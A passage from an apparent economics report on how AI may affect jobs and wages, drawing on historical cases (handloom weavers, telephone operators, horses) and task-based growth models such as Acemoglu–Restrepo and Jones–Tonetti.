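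Most occupations that receive many automation patents also receive many augmentation patents, so the effect on workers depends on the balance between the two. Automation reduced demand for labour more in the four decades after 1980 than in the four decades before, while augmentation did not raise demand any more than it had before. Autor and colleagues stress that their measures of exposure are too imprecise to support a definitive conclusion about this change.

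Demand also creates new work. Occupations that faced growing competition from Chinese imports after 1990 lost jobs and added fewer new job titles. Occupations that gained customers as the population's age mix changed added more, especially in services such as nursing and housekeeping. Government spending had a similar effect during the Second World War. American counties that received large state-financed factories had the same share of workers in new job titles as comparable counties in 1940, but a share 0.35 percentage points higher in 1950. People who already lived there took much of the new work.

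AI could affect occupations the way the imports did or the way the extra customers did. If it supplies what an occupation produces more cheaply than its workers do, the import evidence suggests the occupation will shrink and stop generating new specialities. If AI instead makes buyers richer, they will want more of other things, some of which may need people to produce them.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

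Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured the same balance without looking at job titles at all. Their 2019 paper starts from labour's share of income within each American industry. They first remove the part of any change that movements in wages and the cost of capital can explain, and attribute what is left to tasks passing between people and machines. If the remainder is negative over a five-year period, they count it as displacement. If it is positive, they count it as reinstatement, meaning that new tasks for people have outweighed automation. Adding up the industries gives an effect on the demand for labour in the whole economy, in per cent a year:

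| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48 | +0.47 | about 0 |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* reports that before 1987, the displacement of workers by automation and their reinstatement in new tasks cancelled out. Total pay per head of population grew by 2.5% a year, mostly because productivity rose. After 1987, displacement sped up by nearly half and reinstatement slowed by a quarter. The net loss of 0.35% a year adds up to about 10% over thirty years, and rising productivity had to offset it before workers gained anything.

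The method's weakness is that it attributes to changes in tasks whatever it can't otherwise explain. If employers gained bargaining power, or firms moved their labour-intensive work abroad, labour's share would fall and the calculation would count the fall as displacement. The method also understates both displacement and the creation of new tasks, because an industry that automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years contributes only the difference. Still, the patent study used quite different data and also found automation taking a heavier toll in recent decades, which makes it more likely that the change is real.

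Both studies imply that new work was already failing to keep pace with displacement before generative AI. The early post-war balance between the two was not inevitable, and it lasted about forty years. If AI doubled displacement from its recent rate, to 1.4% a year, reinstatement would have to quadruple to match it. If reinstatement fell short, faster productivity growth could still raise wages, but labour's share of income would fall.

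### New work in an economy with AI

The census index contains only jobs that people hold. When a technology creates a task that a machine does from the start, no job title appears, and Autor and colleagues say they cannot measure such tasks. We therefore know how many new occupations people got, but not what share of all new tasks went to people, and this gap matters for AI.

That share matters more with general-purpose AI, which can compete with people for new tasks. A new occupation will employ people only if they do the work better or more cheaply than AI. Models in which new tasks keep labour in demand generally assume that people start with an advantage in those tasks.

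Suppose law firms start paying people $40 to check each AI-drafted contract. The job lasts as long as people catch errors that software misses. Once another AI system can check contracts equally well for $2, firms may want far more checking, but a person would have to accept about $2 a contract to compete.

The pay premium for new kinds of work shrinks over time. In recent American data, workers whose job titles entered the occupational index between 2000 and 2018 earn about 4.7% more than similar workers in titles that existed by 1970. The premium is about 1.6% for titles from 1980 to 2000, and there is none for titles from the 1970s. Autor and colleagues think new work pays well because few people have the skills for it at first, and that the advantage fades as the skills spread or go out of date. People need years to train, but if an AI system can learn the skill in months, the premium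 might last only months, and the job might not last much longer.

Some new work looks less vulnerable to AI. By the same study's classification, only about a third of Americans who now have new job titles do work that arose from new technology. The rest do things like planning conferences or providing drama therapy, which became common because tastes changed or incomes rose. If AI makes people richer, they may want more of these services, and may want a human to provide them. But the wage premium for such work is only about 1% after adjusting for education, occupation and place, compared with nearly 4% for technology-linked work.

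#### What AI has created so far

The census record can't yet show whether AI is creating occupations, because its latest titles date from 2018. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes mostly from job advertisements.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts the kinds of job with at least five advertisements in a quarter that mention AI in the title. The United States had 264 in early 2022, 159 a year later and 822 in early 2026, when they made up about one in twelve of all the kinds of job on the site. Nearly two-thirds of the 822 were outside the technology sector.

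Most of these AI jobs are existing occupations with new titles. American employers advertised for a "Physical Therapist (AI Documentation)" and a "Real Estate Agent – AI Lead System Included", but these are old occupations that have gained a tool. The number of kinds of job that mention AI also doesn't show how many people do them.

Some roles do look newer. Firms now hire people to advise on adopting AI, to teach staff and students to use it, and to write or check the data that developers train it on. Those who work on training data include language specialists and other experts, whose job is to pass their knowledge on to a model. If they succeed, there may be less work for others in their field, and eventually less need for trainers.

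Demand is also growing for forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a client's organisation to connect AI to its data and routines. Listings for them rose from about 300 to over 5,000 in a year, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*. The software company Palantir created the role in the mid-2000s, so AI has expanded this occupation rather than created it. Even 5,000 listings is tiny in a country with well over 100 million jobs. The work exists because people are still needed to install AI systems in complicated organisations. Much of it is software engineering, the field in which AI has advanced fastest, so people are unlikely to keep all of it.

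The largest figure is LinkedIn's count of 1.3 million new jobs added by AI, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026). This counts only additions, so it can't show whether AI has created more jobs than it has removed. A University of Maryland project analysed 155 million American job advertisements since 2018 and found no evidence that AI had reduced overall demand for workers, according to Georgia CEO's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026). The project also found a surge in AI jobs, but from a base of only 0.28% of advertisements.

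AI could also help workers by increasing demand for existing occupations, as happened when people left farming. Suraj Srinivasan of Harvard Business School and co-authors found signs of this in American job vacancies between 2019 and March 2025. *Enhance or Eliminate?*, an article that the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics reposted, reports that in their data advertisements fell by 13% for one group of jobs but grew by 20% for jobs with more analytical, technical or creative work, which AI might enhance. However, whether AI enhances or replaces a job can change as the systems improve, and since early 2025 they have improved most at analytical and technical work.

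Current studies may be missing new occupations. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that these studies track occupations that already have data, so they would overlook any that are forming now. The Census Bureau's index of occupations took decades to list the Wright brothers' line of work, and it added "artificial intelligence specialist" only in 2000, long after the first AI researchers began work.

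That delay is little comfort to people who lose work in the meantime. In past transitions, young people were the first to take up new work, but some early evidence suggests that AI is reducing employment among young workers. If firms stop hiring beginners, the people best placed to move into new occupations may never get the experience they need to do so.

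## Case histories of weavers, telephone operators and horses

English handloom weavers lost their livelihoods in the early nineteenth century, and American telephone operators lost their jobs to dial telephones between the world wars. Historians have traced where many people in both groups went. The comparison includes horses because nearly all their work disappeared for good, which is why pessimists about AI cite them.

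### Handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth mainly involves spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300 hours. Weavers still had to turn all the cheap yarn into cloth on handlooms.

Weavers therefore prospered. Acemoglu and Johnson report estimates that between 1780 and 1800 a weaver earned about 40 shillings for a four-day week. The trade was easy to learn, a loom cost little and families could work at home. Thousands of people took up weaving, including spinners who had lost their work to the machines. Spinners had rioted against the machines in 1779 but didn't try again to stop them, probably because they could turn to weaving.

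Weavers' pay then collapsed, although the number of weavers kept rising for years. (A shilling was 12 pence.)

| | 1806 | 1820 | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | about 240,000 |
| A weaver's weekly earnings | 240 pence | 99 pence | 75 pence |
| Power looms in Britain | almost none | 14,150 | at least 100,000 |

Around 1800, a weaver's weekly earnings bought about 281 pounds of food, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By the early 1820s they bought 103 pounds. These figures come from a parliamentary inquiry held because weavers were asking for help, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate. But wage records show the same fall, as do accounts by people with no sympathy for the weavers.

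The power loom seems to explain only part of the handloom weavers' ruin. Their earnings fell by nearly 60% between 1806 and 1820, when Britain had few power looms and the early ones were hardly faster than handlooms. Overcrowding in the trade probably explains much of that first fall. Anyone could become a weaver, and as the price per piece dropped, weavers worked longer hours and made still more cloth. The power loom then ended any chance of recovery. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could make up to 15 times as much cloth as a weaver at home.

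If that is right, good pay disappeared from the trade that had taken in the spinners partly because the trade was so easy to enter. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI could likewise push down pay in any occupation that many of them can join quickly.

Weavers stayed in the trade for decades after their pay collapsed to less than a decent living. The historian David Landes thought they were too attached to their independence to accept factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work. Cotton factories added only about 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, no other industry near the weavers was booming, and the enclosure of common land had made it harder to go back to farming.

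Cheap yarn made weavers more valuable because machines could spin but couldn't yet weave. People whose work is more valuable today because AI does the step before theirs could be in the same position as a weaver in 1790.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers make local connections themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, which ran most of the American network, replaced operators with automatic switches in more than half of the network.

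Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared changes in cities that had switched to dial with changes in cities that hadn't. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. They found the dates in AT&T's archives and in more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually switched at once, and 261 of these had done so by 1940. When a city switched depended mainly on its size, which they allowed for, and employment had been moving similarly in both groups beforehand.

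The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a switch. The economists wanted to find out what happened to the women who already had the job, but the usual ways of matching census records don't work when women change their surnames at marriage. So the economists used family trees that people had built on a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later. For comparison, they traced women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods who had other jobs.

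Operators in cities that switched were eight percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Those over 25 were about seven points less likely to be working at all. Those who still worked had moved into occupations that typically paid around 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in. Up to 40% of operators left each year anyway, many of them to marry, and the average losses would have been larger if most had meant to stay. Women who had made a career of the job lost the most.

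Young women who reached working age after the switch did better, and their employment rate didn't fall. The share of working women aged 16 to 25 who were operators dropped by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial jobs rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Women in their early twenties tended to find office work at similar pay, while teenagers were more likely to become waitresses, who earned less.

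The result is less precise than it sounds. The lost operator jobs had employed about 0.7% of all the young women studied, including those who didn't work. Feigenbaum and Gross can only just rule out, at roughly the 10% significance level, that employment fell by that much. They also can't rule out that wages rose or fell by as much as 10%.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The two economists infer that employers found new uses for the young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. This is the reinstatement effect, and it appeared within a few years of the displacement that prompted it. Savings on telephone calls didn't create the new jobs. Telephone companies usually raised their prices after switching to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

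But the outcome depended on circumstances. Office work for women was growing across the country in those decades. Employment fell after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and towns that relied on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also adjusted less well.

Automatic switches could connect local calls but couldn't type letters or wait tables, so young women who would once have become operators could still find work as secretaries or waitresses. AI can already write letters as well as answer telephones, so a young woman in the same position today might have to compete with the same software for a secretarial job. The case is good evidence that a local economy can absorb the loss of one large entry-level occupation while others are growing, but much weaker evidence that it can absorb the loss of several at once.

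### Why horses prospered until about 1920

The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, even as railways spread, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). For most of the industrial era, horses therefore seemed to show that technology creates work.

A horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal boat as in a cart. When England built its canals, from about 1750, some people predicted that the country would need far fewer horses. Cheap transport led people to ship far more goods, so demand for horses did not fall.

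Railways destroyed some long-distance work for horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened that year, and by 1833 only one coach a day was left. But trains stopped at stations, and horses had to carry passengers and goods the rest of the way. This increased the demand for horses over short distances, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

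### How the tractor replaced them

The first petrol tractors, which went on sale in 1902 and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, were also partial substitutes. White explains in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that even the smaller models that followed ploughed well but couldn't weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, because they were too heavy and low and their steel wheels were too large.

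Many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing, which took about 60% of the power needed in a year to grow wheat. An early tractor could replace those horses, but the rest of the team still had work to do, which limited what a farmer could save by buying a tractor. In 1915, a tractor maker assured farmers in a sales booklet that they would always keep some horses for light jobs.

Manufacturers then removed the limits one at a time. From 1922, a spinning shaft at the back of the tractor could drive other machines. The Farmall of 1924 had high ground clearance and narrow front wheels, so it could work among growing crops. Rubber tyres, from 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields, and a small model sold from 1934 suited farms that had only one horse or mule. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that general-purpose tractors like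 the Farmall grew from 38% of sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940.

Horses disappeared more slowly than the machines improved. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. But by 1960, the number of horses and mules on farms had fallen 89%, from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to about 3 million. Other counts of the horse population put the fall at about 85%.

Earlier studies had found little difference in cost between farming with horses and farming with tractors. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this comparison was misleading because tractors lowered the price of horses and feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930. Horses looked competitive because they had become cheap, and farmers who already owned some had reason to use them until they wore out. Handloom weavers similarly kept their jobs by accepting lower and lower pay.

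Tractors replaced horses even when feed was cheap, because feed was only part of a horse's upkeep. Each horse took up about three acres of cropland, which could have grown food for people. Farmers also had to look after their animals, and by 1944 tractors were saving them about 760 million hours of that work a year.

The tractor also saved the labour of about 1.7 million farm workers by 1960. Unlike the horses, those workers or their children could enter other occupations.

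### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

In 1966, when horses had nearly disappeared from American farms, the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human workers might be displaced as well. He returned to the subject in 1982, when American unemployment was above 10%. Unemployment soon fell and has been well below that level for most of the time since, so many economists treat the analogy as a failed prediction.

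The main theoretical objection to the idea that machines could replace all workers is comparative advantage. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth argued in 2015 that it was "nonsensical" to imagine machines with a comparative advantage in everything. By definition they are right. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other work than somebody else would, and nobody can have that advantage in every task. But the same was true of horses, which machines still largely replaced.

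Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, where a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile. A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but for each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

A farmer has one tractor, one horse, three acres to plough today, and customers who will pay for hauling. Ploughing all three acres takes the tractor three-fifths of its day, which leaves time to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30, so the horse's day is worth the extra 10 ton-miles.

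Suppose a horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day and hauling sells for 10 cents a ton-mile. The horse earns the farmer a dollar a day, and its feed, stabling and care cost 80 cents, so the farmer keeps it. But factories go on making tractors, and eventually anyone can run one for $3 a day. A tractor hauls 50 ton-miles a day, so competition pushes the price of hauling down to 6 cents a ton-mile. The horse now earns 60 cents a day, 20 cents less than it costs to keep. The farmer sells it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

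Nobody would pay more for a horse than it cost to have a tractor do the same work, and tractors kept getting cheaper. Likewise, an employer won't pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the job equally well. Several writers argued in 2025 that this limit on wages could fall below what a person needs to live on. A human body uses about 100 watts, and software that did a job better on 10 watts could undercut a worker paid only enough to eat.

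Comparative advantage applies to everyone alive today, and yet about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet.

#### Whether computing power stays scarce

Defenders of comparative advantage reply that AI is scarce too, because it runs on limited computing capacity, or compute. An article on Econlib accepts Pascual Restrepo's theoretical result that wages fall towards the cost of the compute needed to replicate a person's skills, but argues that this cost can't fall forever.

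One argument that compute will stay scarce is that the components on chips are approaching the size of atoms, which leaves room for only about a 140-fold increase in density. This is weak evidence, because the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024 while chips became nowhere near 280 times denser, so most of the saving must have come from other improvements. A better argument is that people find more uses for compute as it gets cheaper, which could keep it scarce.

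Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, works out when AI would put less capable people out of work. Suppose an AI system solves 80% of the problems it receives, and each solution is worth $1. For each problem, a firm has to turn a messy need into a clear task, supply the data and arrange to check the result. If that preparation costs 30 cents, firms gain from creating more tasks until all the compute is busy, and the compute needed for a task then rents for 50 cents. A person who saves some of that compute is worth paying. If preparation costs 90 cents, firms stop creating tasks, because each one returns only 80 cents on average. Some compute then stands idle, its price falls to zero, and everyone less capable than the AI is out of work.

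On this account, people will be replaced as horses were only if AI can work without them, there is more compute than there are tasks to use it on, and new tasks cost too much to prepare. Garicano thinks radiologists are safe so far because the first condition is not met, since hospitals still need a person in every case to deal with unusual patients and take responsibility.

This list is useful, but the model takes the amount of compute as given and shows only that wages stay above zero. A horse's daily work was still worth 60 cents when the farmer sold the animal. If firms can keep adding compute cheaply, people's wages could likewise stay positive but be too low to live on.

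### Which differences between horses and people survive

In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok responds to the horse analogy by arguing that engines were close to *perfect substitutes* for horses, meaning that one engine replaced the same number of horses in every task. AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and only slightly ahead, or behind, at others. This difference doesn't protect people by itself. If a tractor replaces five horses at ploughing and ten at hauling, a horse can still cost more to keep than its work is worth. Real horses also had abilities that engines lacked, such as finding their way home and healing their own injuries.

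Tabarrok also argues that people, unlike horses, can use new machines. A farmer can earn more by driving a tractor. This is the most important difference in the historical record because it explains how farmers prospered while the price of food fell. It will continue to hold if investors keep buying machines for people to operate.

A small model shows what that requires. Let an economy's output be

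A × K_h^α × L^(1−α) + B × K_r

L is the number of workers, K_h is the value of the machines they operate, and K_r is the value of the machines that work alone. A measures how productive workers and their machines are together, and B measures how productive the machines that work alone are. α, usually about a third, is the share of income that goes to machines where people work with them. Investors divide their money so that both kinds of machine earn the same return. If B rises while A stays the same, they buy fewer machines for people to use, and wages fall. The wage is proportional to (A ÷ B^α)^(1/(1−α)), so it avoids falling only if A grows at least α times as fast as B.

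If machines that work alone improved by 10% a year, people and their tools would have to improve by about 3.3% a year to keep wages level. If they improved by 2%, which would be good by historical standards, wages would fall by about 2% a year. People's ability to use tools therefore protects their wages only while the tools that need an operator improve fast enough.

Unlike horses, people also buy things from each other. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht points out that demand for human labour reaches zero only if no spending pays for human work at any stage of production. Suppose AI does all the work in 85% of the economy, and human labour makes up at least 30% of the cost of the rest. Labour's share of income is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%.

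Workers could be worse off even if demand for their labour never fell to zero. Demand for horses never did, and the United States still had about 5.3 million of them in 1999. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow more than 13-fold to bring workers' total pay back to its earlier level. Workers' pay would also depend on how much people want to spend on work done by other people, which is a much larger market than horse racing and riding, the main work left to horses.

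The best-supported explanation for why past transitions ended well is that people could learn different work. Spinners became weavers, young women who would have been operators became secretaries, and farm workers went into factories. Horses could only pull and carry, so one general-purpose engine left them with almost nothing to do. People will keep this advantage until AI can learn new work as quickly and cheaply as they can. They still have it, but it is less secure than in 1920, because no machine before AI could learn another occupation at all.

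Ownership is the one difference between people and horses that doesn't depend on what AI can do. People own AI companies and can vote to tax them. That could keep incomes high even if wages collapsed, although the transition would not then be benign by any measure of employment, wages or labour's share. People without capital would also depend on what governments chose to give them. Handloom weavers, few of whom could vote, repeatedly petitioned Parliament for help and got very little.

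## Task-based models in which some work is left to people

Economists use task-based models to explain why the work machines left to people often paid better than before, as weaving did in the 1790s, and under what conditions it would not have. In these models, the economy is a list of tasks. Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and total output depends on all the tasks together.

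### When a machine takes over a task

Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and completes five units of a task in that time, while a machine costs $30 an hour and completes ten. A unit costs $4 by hand and $3 by machine, so the firm automates the task. If the wage were $10, a unit would cost $2 by hand and the firm would keep its workers. In general, a machine takes over a task when

r ÷ b < w ÷ a

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *a* is the number of units a person makes in an hour, *r* is the machine's hourly cost and *b* is the number of units it makes in an hour.

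High wages encourage automation. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, concluded that labour-saving inventions spread only in countries where productivity is already high, which widens the gap between rich and poor countries. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, explain that in the 1998 model automation also raises wages, because people have more capital to work with in the tasks they keep. Higher wages then make the next machine worth buying.

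### A worked example

Take an economy with two tasks, say spinning and weaving, whose output is

Y = 2 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂)

where x₁ is the amount of spinning and x₂ the amount of weaving. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If spinning became twice as expensive relative to weaving, buyers would cut the ratio of spinning to weaving by only about 30%. There are two people, each of whom can make one unit of either task, and the machines can only spin. With competition among employers, the wage equals what a little more labour would add to output.

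| Machine output | Total output | Wage | Income of machine owners | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 83% |
| without limit | tends to 4 | tends to 2 | tends to 0 | tends to 100% |

The wage doesn't change at first, even though output doubles. While the machines make less than two units of yarn, people still do some of the spinning, so another machine that makes a unit adds to output just as another worker would and doesn't make workers scarcer. The whole gain goes to the owners of the machines.

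Once the machines make two units of yarn, both people weave and nobody spins. Extra yarn then no longer replaces anyone's work but makes weaving scarcer relative to yarn, so the wage rises, reaching 1.39 when the machines make ten units. By then yarn is so cheap that the machines' owners earn less from ten units than they did from two. Output can never exceed 4, because two people can do only so much weaving.

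The labour share falls while machines are taking over work that people still do, and it recovers when machines improve only at work they already do. It might therefore never recover in an economy where machines keep taking over new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds in its model that when every task is needed, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs improvement in tasks already automated, and the owners' share of income rises. This would fit the American record since the 1980s better than the recovery in the table does.

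### The three effects on the wage

In the example, the weavers' wage is

w = ½ × (Y ÷ x₂)²

The power is 2 because it is one divided by the elasticity. With more tasks, the formula has the same form, and the wage depends on total output divided by the amount of labor in each task people still do.

We can use this to separate the displacement effect from the productivity effect. When the machines make two units, the person who used to spin has moved into weaving, so x₂ has risen from 1 to 2. If output had stayed at 1, this displacement effect would have cut the wage to a quarter of its old level, 0.125. But output has also doubled, and because of the square, this productivity effect multiplies the wage by four and brings it back to 0.5. The two effects cancel exactly until the machines make two units. After that, nobody is left to displace from spinning, so only the productivity effect remains.

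These results assume that the spinner can learn to weave. If the spinner can't, and the machines make ten units, the weaver earns 1.68, more than in the table, and the spinner earns 0.014. The model therefore explains why workers as a whole gained from automation, but only those who could change trades shared in the gain, as the older telephone operators found.

The reinstatement effect requires a new task. Suppose the machines make two units, and somebody invents a finer yarn that only people can spin, with one person's output worth three units of the old kind. The two people spend about 15% of their time on it, the wage rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the labour share rises from 50% to 75%. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, new tasks in which people have the advantage always raise both the demand for labour and its share of income, while automation always lowers labour's share but can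 raise or lower the demand for labour.

Optimistic and pessimistic models differ in large part over how strongly new tasks offset automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks follow automation and about 60% if new tasks balance it. These figures rest on illustrative assumptions and are not forecasts.

Nakamura and Zeira go further and conclude that unemployment caused by automation should shrink towards zero. In their model, each successive task needs a more expensive machine, so firms will buy it only if wages are high. Wages stay high only if people have many tasks to spread across. Automation can therefore continue only if new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones, in which case each round of automation displaces a smaller fraction of workers.

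This result would be reassuring, but it assumes that the labour share never falls to zero, which Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge is an assumption about the future. It also requires the cost of machines to keep rising from one task to the next. That was a reasonable assumption for physical machines, which engineers had to design for particular jobs. It is much less obvious for a general AI system, which may need little extra investment to take on another kind of office work.

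### Weak links

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, a task that people can't speed up, called a *weak link*, limits the whole economy. The economist Michael Kremer illustrated the idea in 1993 with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed when a rubber seal failed, although its other parts worked. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue that economic growth may be limited by what is essential and hard to improve, however good we become at other things.

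*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), an essay for a general audience by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, centres on this point. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

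His most striking example is infinite software. Suppose AI could do everything that software now does, in unlimited quantities and for nothing. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If some tasks account for a share *s* of spending and become infinitely productive while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would make the country 2% richer. At 0.3, the gain is just under 1%. The intuition is that free software saves people what they now spend on it, and they can't use much more of it without more of everything else.

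For cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, the gain is larger but still modest. If cognitive workers receive a third of national income and the elasticity is 0.3, the formula gives about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, also reports 19%, but with cognitive work making up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that result when the elasticity is 0.2.

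But these figures leave out what happens to the people who used to do the automated work. In the spinning example, unlimited yarn doubles output if one person goes on weaving alone, as the formula predicts, but quadruples it if the former spinner weaves too. If the cognitive workers in Jones's example also moved to the remaining work, the effect on wages could be very large, in either direction.

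Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and the owners of capital each receive a third of income. AI takes over all the cognitive work, and the people who did it move into the other jobs and do them just as well. At an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by 48%. But if the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, twice as many people share it, and the average wage falls by more than 60%. If investment then doubles that stock, the average wage ends up almost 80% higher than at the start. As in Allen's account of Britain, the outcome depends on how quickly investment catches up.

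More investment might not be enough, either. When capital becomes plentiful, machines get cheaper relative to people, so firms automate more tasks. Acemoglu gives conditions under which a larger capital stock lowers wages for this reason.

Jones also applies weak links to single jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and Jones suggests that automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise pay for doing the rest. If AI automates all the tasks, as it might for Uber drivers, pay falls. This plausibly explains why pay can rise, but the number of jobs may not. If each radiologist can handle four times as many patients, hospitals will need fewer of them unless people want a lot more scans.

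### How much past growth came from automation

Weak links imply that better machines would not have produced much growth without also spreading to more tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested this in *Past Automation and Future A.I* on American data since 1950, using a model in which either people or machines can do each task and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

They split the growth of total factor productivity into two pieces:

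productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises output generally. The rest is the extra gain from using machines that improve faster than people, which counts only for the part of the economy's work that machines do. For private business as a whole, the baseline was about −0.1% a year, capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Adding 35% of 3.6 to the baseline gives the actual figure of about 1.2% a year.

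In this accounting, switching from people to machines produces no growth. A firm switches when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. It gains because the machine keeps improving afterwards, while a person doing the same task would hardly have improved.

To make the calculation, the economists needed to know how many tasks firms had automated by each date, and no such record exists. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches for sources and compiles reports, to list the essential tasks in each industry, such as attaching tyres or managing the factory. They also had it estimate what fraction of each task machines did in each decade. Averaged over the tasks, its estimates imply that machines did about 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. At that pace, machines took over roughly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

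Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Owners of capital would have received almost none of the income, because their machines would have been very good at tasks that were no longer scarce.

Without automation over this period, workers would have received nearly all income instead of 58% of it. But annual growth one percentage point lower for 73 years would have left output at less than half its actual level, so by a rough calculation wages would have been almost a fifth lower. If this is right, automation raised American wages even though it kept labour's share of income down.

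#### How far to trust the 87%

The 87% figure is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134% if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell. The dating of automation matters even more. If Deep Research overstated the pace by a factor of two, the lower bound on machines' lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the economists report no lost growth for that case.

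The estimated pace might be too high. The paper's example instructions, for motor vehicles, limit the list to tasks that people already did in 1950. This leaves out tasks that have appeared since, many of which people do. Including them would lower the fraction of work shown as automated today.

The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at five points or more, using a slightly different measure, and by March they put it at three or more. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, Balsinde reports that they attributed around half of past growth to automation. Most of these changes still support the conclusion that spreading machines to more tasks mattered a great deal, but the estimate of how much it mattered varies.

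### Two simulated futures

The same paper uses the model to simulate the future. Machines now help to produce ideas as well as goods, so automation leads to more ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. This feedback speeds up growth, but weak links slow it down.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. In the other, every machine improves as fast as computers and electronics did. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides for a later talk by Jones, growth reaches 13% in the fast case.

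In both simulations, labour's share of income depends on whether people keep some tasks permanently. If 3% of tasks never pass to machines, the labour share rises towards 100%, as in the spinning example, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, the labour share falls to zero. If the fraction of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, workers keep a bit over 60% of income, close to their share today.

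Jones and Tonetti find that in the slow simulation these three paths look the same for the next 75 years. This makes it hard to predict the future of labour from the historical series, since we'd see roughly the same century of steady labour shares whether or not some work stays with people permanently.

### The elasticity, and wages that rise while the labour share falls

The slow growth in these results comes largely from the low elasticity. If it were 0.75, making the cognitive third of the economy infinitely productive would multiply output by 3.4 instead of 1.2, and if it were 1, output would be infinite.

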